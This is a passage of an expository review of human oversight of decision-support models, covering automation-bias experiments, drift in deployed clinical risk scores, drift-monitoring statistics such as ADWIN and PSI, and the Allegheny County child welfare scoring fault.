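In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

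| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a lower bound on the catch rate, because BI-RADS has several grades and a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion but still choose another wrong grade. The figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

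That missing baseline can matter a great deal. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists classified 24 cases, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. Their overall accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed the five cases with wrong advice, on which the dermatologists' accuracy fell from 51% before the advice to 44% after it. Most of the shortfall was there before the AI gave any advice, even though the final 44% is close to the very experienced radiologists' 45.5%. Dermatologists who started with the right answer kept it 85% of the time on average when the AI contradicted it.

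Other groups resisted wrong advice less well. Liu found that wrong advice cut accuracy from 51% to 34% among 244 members of the public judging art. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosing autism were right 62.5% of the time when their AI tool was right and 40% when it was wrong. Warnings may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

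### When accuracy falls partway through

Those experiments compared people's answers after right and wrong advice. The errors in the mammography experiment began only after the tenth image, but the figures above do not show whether the radiologists grew warier as the errors accumulated. Only a handful of experiments have made an aid worse during the session, which resembles drift, and tracked how people's responses changed.

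Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to clinical practice, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its advice was actually right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording to make the malfunction more obvious.

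The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them classified each sound on their own before seeing the advice. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so harder recordings can't explain the decline. Answering first did not protect this group, whose final answers in the last block were right for 52% of recordings, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the advice straight away. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

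The fault would still have shown in the physicians' override record. There were only two possible labels and every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the override rate equalled the share of right answers, 58%. In the first block, one recommendation in ten was wrong and 81% of answers were right, so the override rate must have been between about 9% and 29%. The rate at least doubled, although seven out of eight physicians volunteered nothing about a change.

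This can happen because a worse model contradicts the reviewer's own judgment more often. Suppose someone choosing between two labels is right 70% of the time unaided. They will disagree with a perfect aid on 30% of cases and with one that guesses at random on 50%. If they keep their own answer in half of those disagreements, their override rate rises from 15% to 25%, even though their attitude to the aid hasn't changed. Pooled override records can therefore reveal a fault that hardly any reviewer notices. The effect depends on reviewers still forming their own judgment. Also, most drift is far subtler than an aid that is always wrong.

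Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, used smaller steps and a much longer session. Forty people judged whether each of 300 images was mostly blue or mostly orange, then saw an aid's answer and could switch to it. The aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, dropping ten points every 50 images. Participants received no feedback, and their trust ratings stayed flat. When the aid disagreed with them, they switched to its answer slightly less often as it got worse, by about three percentage points with each drop in accuracy. That trend was only borderline significant by itself. However, another 40 people, whose aid improved from 50% to 100%, showed the opposite trend, and the difference between the groups was clear.

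Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the design but showed people the right answer after every image. Trust still did not track the aid's decline. People who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even after its accuracy had fallen to chance. In both experiments, a survey asking reviewers whether they still trusted the model would have been useless for detecting drift.

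People can also miss a sudden failure, at least over a few cases. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered three rounds of three questions about online videos. Some could watch the videos or ask an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds, then gave plausible wrong answers in the third without warning. In that last round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video got about 20% of their answers right. Those who had watched it scored 5 to 9 points lower than similar viewers with no assistant. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 with a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none. Participants chose whether to watch, so part of the gap between those who watched and those who didn't may be because more careful people chose to watch. They also had little chance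 to notice the switch, since only three questions followed it.

### How many cases it takes

A chess experiment followed people for longer after a sudden drop in an AI's accuracy. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), players chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. In one condition, the AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time for the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time for the last ten. According to Liu's reanalysis, players' final moves were good in 70% of puzzles 11 to 20, 21% of the first five after the drop and 33% of the last five. Players had therefore begun to adjust within ten puzzles, but only 8% of those with an adequate baseline got back to at least 90% of their earlier performance. The moves they chose before seeing the AI's suggestion showed no similar drop in quality. Chong and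 colleagues found that players often blamed themselves for bad results, lost confidence in their own judgment and kept relying on the AI that had caused those results.

*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on how quickly people notice changes in an aid's accuracy. In its ship-identification task, the aid was right 90% of the time for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% of the time for the next 40, depending on the group, before recovering. After every ship, the students learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time. Their estimates moved towards the true accuracy but lagged behind it.

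Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, fitted several mathematical models of learning to these estimates. The simplest successful one is the delta rule:

$$q_t = q_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x_t - q_{t-1})$$

Here q is the person's estimate of the aid's accuracy, and x is 1 if the aid was right on the latest case and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α is the fraction of the difference x − q that the person adds to the estimate. A version that fitted better uses two of these rules, one slow and one fast. The person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart, as happens after a cluster of errors.

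In the group whose aid dropped to 30% accuracy, the average slow learning rate was 0.04, so a person needs 17 cases to close half the gap between the old accuracy and the new one. Two errors in a row also trigger the fast estimate, and at 30% accuracy this happens almost at once. In the group whose aid dropped only to 70%, the average slow rate was 0.01. Closing half the gap at that rate takes about 69 cases, but the drop lasted only 40.

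Some students did not seem to learn at all. Among those whose answers clearly fitted one model better than the others, a model with no learning fitted best for 4% of those given the largest drop in the aid's accuracy, 26% of those given the middle drop and 47% of those given the smallest. Even the smallest drop tripled the aid's error rate, from 10% to 30%, and the students had feedback on every case. The lender's drift from 5% to 10% is much smaller, and its officers get no such feedback.

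No published experiment appears to have compared a sudden loss of accuracy with a gradual loss of the same size, so whether gradual decline is harder to notice remains open. The ship task suggests that it probably is, because a gradual decline is a series of small drops, and many people in that task failed to learn from small drops. Holland and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people's trust in an aid fell as its accuracy declined continuously from 100% to 50%. But trust also fell in a group whose aid was steadily improving, so the fall is weak evidence that anyone noticed the decline.

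### Feedback and independent knowledge

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested directly whether people need feedback to learn that an aid is bad. Students answered science and logic questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for a set answer. On the first four it was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had given correctly and with high confidence. The share of students who kept their correct answer is a catch rate:

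| | After four right answers from the assistant | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each question | 33% | 79% |
| No feedback | 62% | 52% |

Students who received feedback became much better at resisting an assistant that had misled them. They also became easier to mislead if the assistant had been right, which is how reviewers come to miss later errors from a model with a good record. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. Reviewers in the blind period also lack feedback. For example, a loan officer who accepted four bad recommendations last month cannot yet know that they were bad.

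Far fewer students also gave in when the assistant only stated its answer. With feedback and a good record, 25% gave in, compared with 67% after a conversation. Reviewers who see only a credit score may therefore do better than reviewers of a model that writes persuasive explanations.

People can sometimes spot a wrong output without feedback if they know enough about the case. On the first question, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded students 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, in two of the experiments combined. Students already held confident views on these questions. On questions where they were unsure, the assistant was about as persuasive when wrong as when right. Access to the source similarly helped the video watchers spot wrong outputs.

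It is less clear whether people should have to decide before they see the output. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that people who had judged a pair of faces first were sceptical of advice that contradicted them, but this also made them hesitant about correct advice. Deciding first did not help the physicians. Training does not always help either. In a logic task that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial made people better at estimating their own scores but no better at resisting wrong advice.

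### Giving up on a machine that is still better

People can also abandon a good aid too readily. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. They called this algorithm aversion. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* attributes it to people expecting machines to be perfect and so giving each error too much weight. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance in ten. In others, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected.

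People are less willing to follow an algorithm when they have seen it make errors or when they want to look competent. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people with reason to care about how others saw them followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the recommendations were 85% accurate, but the answers they gave instead were right about 25% of the time.

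Aversion raises the false override rate, so a single memorable mistake could set off the lender's override chart even when the model is no worse than before. Aversion and over-reliance can also occur in the same people. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely both to follow wrong advice about ear infections and to reject right advice. Such reviewers have a low catch rate and a high false override rate, so their override rate barely changes when the model gets worse.

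Perhaps more often, the rates at which people override wrong and correct outputs rise and fall together. In Liu's reanalysis of the art task, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). This supports the assumption that the lender's relaxed officers overrode fewer correct outputs as well as fewer wrong ones.

There is little evidence on decision time. Møller and colleagues found that a helpful assistant made people about 10% faster with short videos and 25% faster with longer ones. In the experiment on image concerns, people overrode more recommendations without taking significantly longer, so decision time may be a poor guide to how people are using a model's output.

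### From a short session to months of work

The experiments show that the share of wrong outputs people catch depends on the people, the task and the feedback they get. Jones and colleagues raised it from 33% to 79% only by changing what had happened in the previous four conversations. A lender therefore cannot assume that a catch rate measured in mammography applies to its own reviewers.

Errors are also far more common in the laboratory than at work. The physicians saw 20 wrong recommendations in 40 cases. A loan officer who reviews 70 applications a week, with a model that is wrong on 5% of them, would take nearly six weeks to see that many. If constant reliability breeds complacency, as the 1993 experiment suggests, the officer will probably catch a smaller share of errors than someone who sees one in every other case.

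Other differences have the opposite effect or an unknown one. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that mistakes in its face-matching experiments had no consequences, which may have made people more willing to agree with the AI than they would be at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises the possibility that radiologists change their threshold for suspicion when a reading list contains more cancers than usual, which would alter both their catch rate and their false override rate. Planted cases in live work avoid some of these problems because reviewers are doing their real job with its usual mix of cases.

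A session of about an hour is also too short to show the fatigue, boredom and loss of skill that can build up over months. Participants nearly always work alone, while reviewers in an office talk to each other. Only six of 48 physicians noticed that the AI had stopped working, but if all 48 had shared a department, one of those six might have told the others.

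## Follow-up studies of deployed models: how much they drift and what detects it

Researchers who study a model already in use have to wait for outcomes and compare them with old predictions because, unlike experimenters, they can't choose which outputs are wrong.

### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score to estimate a veteran's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared each veteran's last score of the year, from 2016 to 2020, with what had happened by the following March. The data included about 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans. The version studied went into use only in January 2019, so the study applied its formula to earlier records to see how it would have performed.

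The VA converts each predicted risk into a rank from 0 to 99, and several of its offices treat veterans ranked 90 or above as high-risk. The yearly results for that group were:

| Scores from December | Average predicted risk, all veterans | Veterans who had an event (hospital or death) | High-risk flags that were right | Events among flagged veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
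| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

The share of flags that were correct fell by four percentage points. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this meant about 18,000 extra false positives. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the model ranked veterans about as well as before.

In fact, the flagged group included nearly half of all events in every year. But the score always flags the top tenth of veterans, and by 2020 there were a fifth fewer events to find:

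$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\text{share of events flagged} \times \text{event rate}}{\text{share of veterans flagged}} = \frac{0.48 \times 3.0\%}{10\%} \approx 14\%$$

The average predicted risk barely changed while the event rate fell, so veterans with the same predicted risk were now less likely to be hospitalized. This looks more like concept drift than a change in the mix of patients.

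Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores, and linked the later decline to the pandemic. But the share of flags that were correct had already dropped by 2.7 points for the scores from December 2019. Most of the 90 days after those scores had passed before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals in mid-March 2020, so something else probably contributed to the decline.

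A doctor could hardly have noticed this change, because of every 50 veterans flagged, about 41 had no event in the 2018 group and about 43 had none in the 2020 group.

The VA also tracks the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit, but this showed no sign of the drift either. It was 2.9% in 2018, 2.6% in 2019 and 2.8% in 2020. Over the same period, false positives rose from 61% to 69% of the flagged veterans who had a visit. Some of those visits may still have been worthwhile, because palliative care can help people who are not about to die. Ravi Parikh, the study's senior author, makes this point in an interview, HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*.

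The study's figures also show that doctors were as selective in 2020 as in 2018, although the flagged group contained more false positives. In both years, about 6% of flagged veterans who went on to have an event had a palliative visit, compared with about 2.2% of those who did not. With those two rates fixed, the change in the group would lower the overall visit rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is less than it ordinarily varies from year to year. The visit rate is only a rough stand-in for an acceptance rate, since a visit could come before the December score. Still, much as with the lender's override rate, a small change in errors was hard to see in the total.

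Kolla and colleagues analysed the data between 2023 and 2024, several years after the decline. Parikh says in the interview that correction too often comes only after a retrospective study.

### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

Staff noticed another model's failure within weeks. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic Systems to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched it off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports a 43% rise in alerts. The pandemic had changed who was in the hospital, and fever had become a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis. The hospital's governing committee for clinical AI made the decision to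 switch the model off, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*.

The sepsis model could issue more alerts when its inputs changed, and the extra alerts interrupted people. The CAN score always flags a tenth of veterans, so a chart of the number flagged would have been flat. Monitoring such a score requires tracking the predicted risks used to calculate the ranks, but for CAN even these hardly changed on average.

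### Comparing predictions with outcomes as they arrive

A model is well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. In 2020, Sharon Davis and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center published a monitor that checks calibration continuously instead of once a year.

The monitor first estimates how predictions currently relate to outcomes. In its simplest form, if p is the predicted risk and q the risk that recent outcomes imply, the relation is

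$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. Each time an outcome arrives, the monitor adjusts a and b slightly towards values that would have predicted it better. Suppose a hospital improves its care until a settles at −0.55 while b stays at 1. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% then has a true risk of about 6%, and one with a predicted risk of 30% has a true risk of about 20%. Each patient's calibration error is the gap between p and q, here about 4 and 10 percentage points.

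The monitor then looks for a rise in these errors using adaptive windowing (ADWIN), a method Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007. ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors in order and tries splitting it at different points into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would readily explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the model is stable, which makes small changes easier to detect, and shrinks after a change. Davis and her team made the test one-sided, so it sounds an alarm only when errors grow. The records left in the window then serve as data for repairing the model.

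A separate test selects the smallest change that works: leaving the model alone, correcting a, correcting both a and b, or fitting a more flexible curve.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported that a drift monitor was highly accurate on simulated data. Davis and colleagues later applied it to a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that the monitor led to one retraining and two recalibrations over six years, and that the maintained model was better calibrated than the original, which overestimated the risk.

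In the 2025 study, Davis and colleagues replayed 11 years of VA surgery records, covering about 1.7 million cases. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. The models follow the design of a risk calculator that surgeons use, though no surgeon used these versions. The monitor led them to recalibrate the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. All three models needed a correction in 2014, the first year after training. In 2020, the pneumonia and readmission models needed two corrections each, while the mortality model needed none.

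These repairs kept all three models calibrated but restored accuracy only for the readmission model, which still identified a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start. Because the monitor pooled all patients, it could miss a decline in one group. The original pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and the recalibrations helped both groups without closing the gap. The original model's calibration gap between men and women narrowed because its predictions for men got worse.

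We don't know when the drift in the surgical records began, so we can't tell how late the alarms were. The records do show how often a model may need attention when outcomes arrive within 30 days. For credit-card loans, outcomes might take up to two years to reach the same monitor.

Treatment can also distort the comparison, because if a doctor acts on a correct warning and prevents the event, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the problems specific to clinical AI. Covariate shift and concept drift can both lower accuracy, so the paper recommends a separate chart for each to show investigators where to start.

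### Monitors that need no outcomes

An organisation can still watch the model's inputs and scores during the blind period. Feng and colleagues suggest control charts for individual inputs, including how often each is missing. They also suggest that the people responsible for a model join the hospital's mailing lists, so they hear about a new treatment guideline before it disrupts the predictions.

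Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to compare the current spread of scores, or of one input, with the spread at approval. They divide the scores into bands and calculate

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

where e_i is the share of cases in band i at approval and a_i the share now. Suppose the lender sets four bands that each held a quarter of applicants at approval, and weaker applicants then begin to arrive:

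| Score band | At approval | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

The usual threshold is 0.2, so the lender would investigate. Solozobov objects that this threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rate. One reason is that PSI depends on the number of cases. With B bands, n new cases and a large sample from the time of approval, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B−1)/n. For 1,400 applications in four bands, that is 0.002. For 50 applications in ten bands, it is 0.18, which is almost enough to trigger an investigation when nothing has changed.

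A high PSI can also be harmless, as in the OCC's example of the card offer that attracted weak applicants. In its other example, the odds of repayment at a given score halved, but the PSI would have been close to zero if the same kinds of people had kept applying.

Monitoring more inputs adds false alarms, just as repeating a test every week does. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* examines this problem. If 52 independent checks run each week, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 41% of weeks will have at least one false alarm.

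Parikh recommends monitoring inputs such as missing laboratory results and the use of telehealth. Kolla and colleagues found large shifts in 19 of the CAN score's inputs, including office visits, telephone consultations and hospital stays, so this kind of monitoring would probably have raised an alarm. But most of these shifts came between 2019 and 2020, after the largest one-year fall in the share of flags that were correct. When they retrained the model without the shifted inputs, it drifted just as much. An alarm would have been a good reason to check outcomes, but it would have given little help in fixing the model.

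A third approach estimates performance from the model's confidence. If a fraud model gives each of 100 transactions an 80% chance of being fraudulent, and its probabilities are reliable, about 80 of them are fraudulent. The bank can make this estimate the same day. The method still works when the mix of cases changes, but only if the probabilities stay reliable. The CAN predictions from December 2020 imply about 200,000 events among 5.5 million veterans, but only about 163,000 occurred. This method would have missed the shortfall because it would have used the same outdated probabilities.

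### What the card-fraud simulation tested

Solozobov combined all three approaches in his card-fraud simulation. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and monitored 52 inputs, the scores and the model's uncertainty over the next five 30-day windows. To imitate covariate shift, he added random noise to three inputs and increased it with each window. For mixed drift, he added noise and changed between 3% and 30% of the fraud labels. For concept drift, he left the inputs unchanged and relabelled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate, until the fraud rate fell to 0.2%.

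The combined monitor's perfect record on covariate shift and mixed drift is partly due to the study's design. Solozobov counted a detection when the monitor's composite score fell at least 0.05 below its value for the same window without the injected drift, but a real bank has no undisturbed copy of its data for comparison. In the first window, the noise reduced the composite from 0.751 to 0.653. Without injected drift, the composite still fell to 0.607 by the second window, because it also reflects the age and incompleteness of the fraud labels. A bank that watched only the composite could easily have confused drift with ageing labels. The component that tracked inputs gave a much clearer signal, falling from 0.95 to zero as soon as the noise began.

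The change that triggered that alarm also did no harm. Solozobov measured the fraud model by its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of fraud caught. In the first window, F1 was 0.178 without noise and 0.179 with it. With concept drift, F1 fell from 0.162 in the first window to 0.008 in the last, but the monitor's readings were identical to those without drift.

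No refinement of the monitor would have helped. Its readings all depend on the inputs, X, because a fixed model also calculates its scores and its confidence from X. If P(X) is the same before and after the change, then

$$P(\text{alarm after the change}) = P(\text{alarm before the change}) = \text{the false-alarm rate}$$

So the monitor is no more likely to raise an alarm when the model has failed than when it is working. Collecting more transactions or combining more tests of the inputs does not change this. Comparing the model with a second fixed model that uses the same inputs does not change it either, although Solozobov rates such comparisons as moderately able to detect concept drift. The second model can help only if it has learned from newer outcomes or uses other information.

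Real concept drift will often disturb some input slightly, which a monitor may detect. Fraudsters who deliberately imitate ordinary customers try to avoid causing such changes. Solozobov proposes checking a sample of true outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest time the organisation could tolerate an undetected fault.

### Whether overrides lead or lag

Reviewers who know something that X leaves out can overcome this limit. Solozobov's ratings, which he did not test, allow for this. He rates the operational signals that he calls lagging, including overrides and complaints, as moderately able to detect concept drift, and input and score monitors as unable to detect it.

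Overrides lag an input chart that updates within minutes, but they can still come long before loan repayments. Grouping overrides with complaints hides a difference in timing, since a reviewer can override a recommendation before it affects anyone, while a customer normally complains after a decision has taken effect.

How soon the override rate rises after a model drifts depends on why reviewers override. Solozobov suggests that operators send more cases for review as they lose trust in the model. Losing trust takes time, as the ship-identification experiment showed. But reviewers who judge each case for themselves, like the physicians who listened to heart sounds, can override more often without first losing trust in the model or seeing outcome data.

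A heart sound gives the physician direct evidence about whether the recommendation is right. The CAN score is a forecast, and a doctor who examines a flagged veteran in December cannot tell whether that person will be in hospital by March. If hospital stays become rarer for reasons that don't show in individual cases, the doctor has no more basis for overriding the score than before. Overrides are therefore more likely to give early warning of drift in models that classify something the reviewer can examine, such as a scan or a document, than in models that predict an event months away.

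## A natural experiment: wrong risk scores at a child welfare hotline

For many months, a software fault showed wrong risk scores to workers answering a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Researchers could not ethically have set up such an experiment. Because the county kept its records, they could later calculate the correct scores and compare them with what the workers did.

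### The score and the flag

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 and still uses it, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call worker looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate, or "screen in," the case. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations, such as sexual abuse, so the tool supports decisions about the rest.

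Version 1 combined two models. One estimated the chance that a court would place the child outside the home within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Each model used more than 100 facts from child welfare, jail, mental health and other records, and the tool turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20. The worker saw only the highest score for any child on the call. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two children. The older scores 12 and 15 on the two models and the younger scores 7 and 11, so the worker sees 15.

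The tool labelled a case a "mandatory screen-in" if any child scored 18 or more on the placement model. Workers could still screen the case out with a supervisor's approval, and that counts as an override here. The county "documented and reviewed" these overrides, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

### Zeros in place of records

The fault affected the model's inputs. As De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), live database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero for counts and yes-or-no facts. A parent's earlier contacts with child services could therefore be left out of the calculation. Losing a record often lowered the score, but could raise it if the model treated that record as a sign of lower risk.

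The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes a mistake that probably caused at least some of the zeros. Programmers had set some variables to read from the tables that store data after a call, instead of the temporary tables that hold it during the call. Before launch, researchers had checked that the county's system gave the same scores as their own, but they used historical cases, whose data was already complete.

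A zero also looks like an ordinary value. Version 2 of the tool sets a variable to zero whenever the data needed to calculate it is missing, according to the department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). If version 1 followed the same rule, nobody could tell from a zero whether a parent had no jail record or the query had failed to find one.

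### How workers treated the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and her co-authors studied 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out cases the county was legally required to investigate and cases already under investigation. They then recalculated the scores from the stored records.

Workers overrode the tool by not screening in 34% of all the cases it showed as mandatory and 43% of those it wrongly showed as mandatory. The contrast was larger for shown scores of 11 to 15, where workers screened in almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Investigators, who could not see the scores, then opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others.

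A 2022 revision by the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, counts 23,626 referrals over the same period and supports only part of this result. It gives the number of flags after the tool's launch:

| | Tool showed the flag | Tool did not show the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Recalculated score did not | 41 | 8,056 |

There were only 41 wrong flags. If the 57% figure is based on a similar number, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so it is statistically indistinguishable from 66%. The revision also contains weak evidence of automation bias. The odds that workers would screen in a case were about 2.4 times as high when it had a wrong flag as in similar cases without one, although this difference fell short of the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

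The evidence on missing flags is stronger. The tool omitted more than two-thirds of the flags it should have shown, yet workers screened in about 77% of the cases that called for a flag, whether or not it appeared. Before the tool existed, they screened in 65% of such cases.

Several things could have made the workers look better at correcting scores than they were. The errors were not random, since zeros can erase records only for families that have some, and Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the errors from the features of a case. Among cases with the same recalculated score, the odds that workers screened in a case were about 1.7 times as high when its score had been underestimated as when it had been correct. If workers had simply ignored the wrong scores, they should have screened in both groups at about the same rate. The underestimated cases were probably riskier in ways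 that even the recalculated score did not capture.

Information about a family also changes as a case develops. Some scores may therefore look too low in hindsight because a worker screened the case in and an investigator then recorded more. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores less than the zeros did.

Most errors were also small. In the revision's counts, only 22% of shown scores exactly matched the recalculated ones, but just 10% of cases were off by more than five points. The study therefore gives little evidence about how workers would respond to large errors. It also covers a single county, where workers saw one number. In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, workers also saw a score for each child and a chart of how often children at each score were later removed from home.

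### Why the workers could compensate

The call workers had advantages that most participants in laboratory experiments on automation bias lack. They heard the caller, could open the family's original records, and often spent 30 to 60 minutes on a referral. Many had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a family without a score. The researchers could not test which of these advantages mattered most, and they question whether workers hired later would do as well.

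A survey of the workers suggests that this protection was fragile. More than 60% said they rarely or never searched the records again after seeing a high score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Some had already searched before seeing the score, which would protect them from a wrong one. Others thought another search was unnecessary because the score already used the same data, which was sometimes untrue during the fault.

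### Whether override records would have exposed the fault

An override monitor would almost certainly have missed this fault. The fault's largest effect was that the tool failed to flag some cases, and a worker who screened in an unflagged case was not overriding a recommendation. The override record covers only the 932 flags that the tool showed, of which 41 (4.4%) were wrong.

Those counts and the override rates from the 2020 paper give a rough estimate of the wrong flags' effect on the overall override rate. If workers overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the wrong ones, they overrode about 33.6% of the correct ones, so the wrong flags raised the overall rate by only 0.4 points. The tool showed about 55 flags a month, so chance alone would move the monthly rate by about 6 points. Even if workers had overridden every wrong flag, the county would have needed about 1,050 flags to see a rise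 of two standard deviations, more than the tool showed in the 17 months studied.

The county could instead have monitored how often workers screened in cases with middling scores, but the researchers found the large contrast there, between 60% and 30%, only after they recalculated the scores and separated the underestimated cases from the others. On the day of the call, a worker's decision to investigate a family with a score of 13 looked like ordinary disagreement with the score.

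There also seems to have been no fault-free period for a baseline. The county confirmed to the Associated Press that the tool sometimes showed wrong scores for more than two years, according to a republished version of the story, *An algorithm that controls child neglect raises concerns*. Version 1 ran for only about 28 months, from August 2016 to November 2018. Its first four months had another problem, because the tool could then score a call only if it found a child in the county's records, which excluded many newborns. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) leaves those months out of its analysis.

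The fault was there from the start, so the override rate did not change suddenly. Supervisors let workers screen out 37% of flagged cases in the first full year and 39% over the two years to November 2018. Charting the override rate to detect a rise therefore could not have revealed the fault.

Practice before the tool is hard to use as a baseline because it was changing too. According to the department's *Using Integrated Data to Support Practice*, workers had once screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases. A change in state law then increased the number of calls. In the 19 months before launch, workers were already screening out 35% of the cases that would have carried a flag, so 39% is less alarming than the earlier rate makes it look.

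The county noticed that overrides were common and attributed them to the workers' habits. Many flagged children were older, and their cases often did not feel like abuse or neglect to the staff. The county considered pushing workers to agree with the tool more often. In an open letter, Virginia Eubanks (2018), a critic of automated welfare systems, instead took the county's statement that staff had rejected 30% of the highest-risk cases as evidence that the tool was often wrong. Both explanations were consistent with the override rate, but neither involved the zeros.

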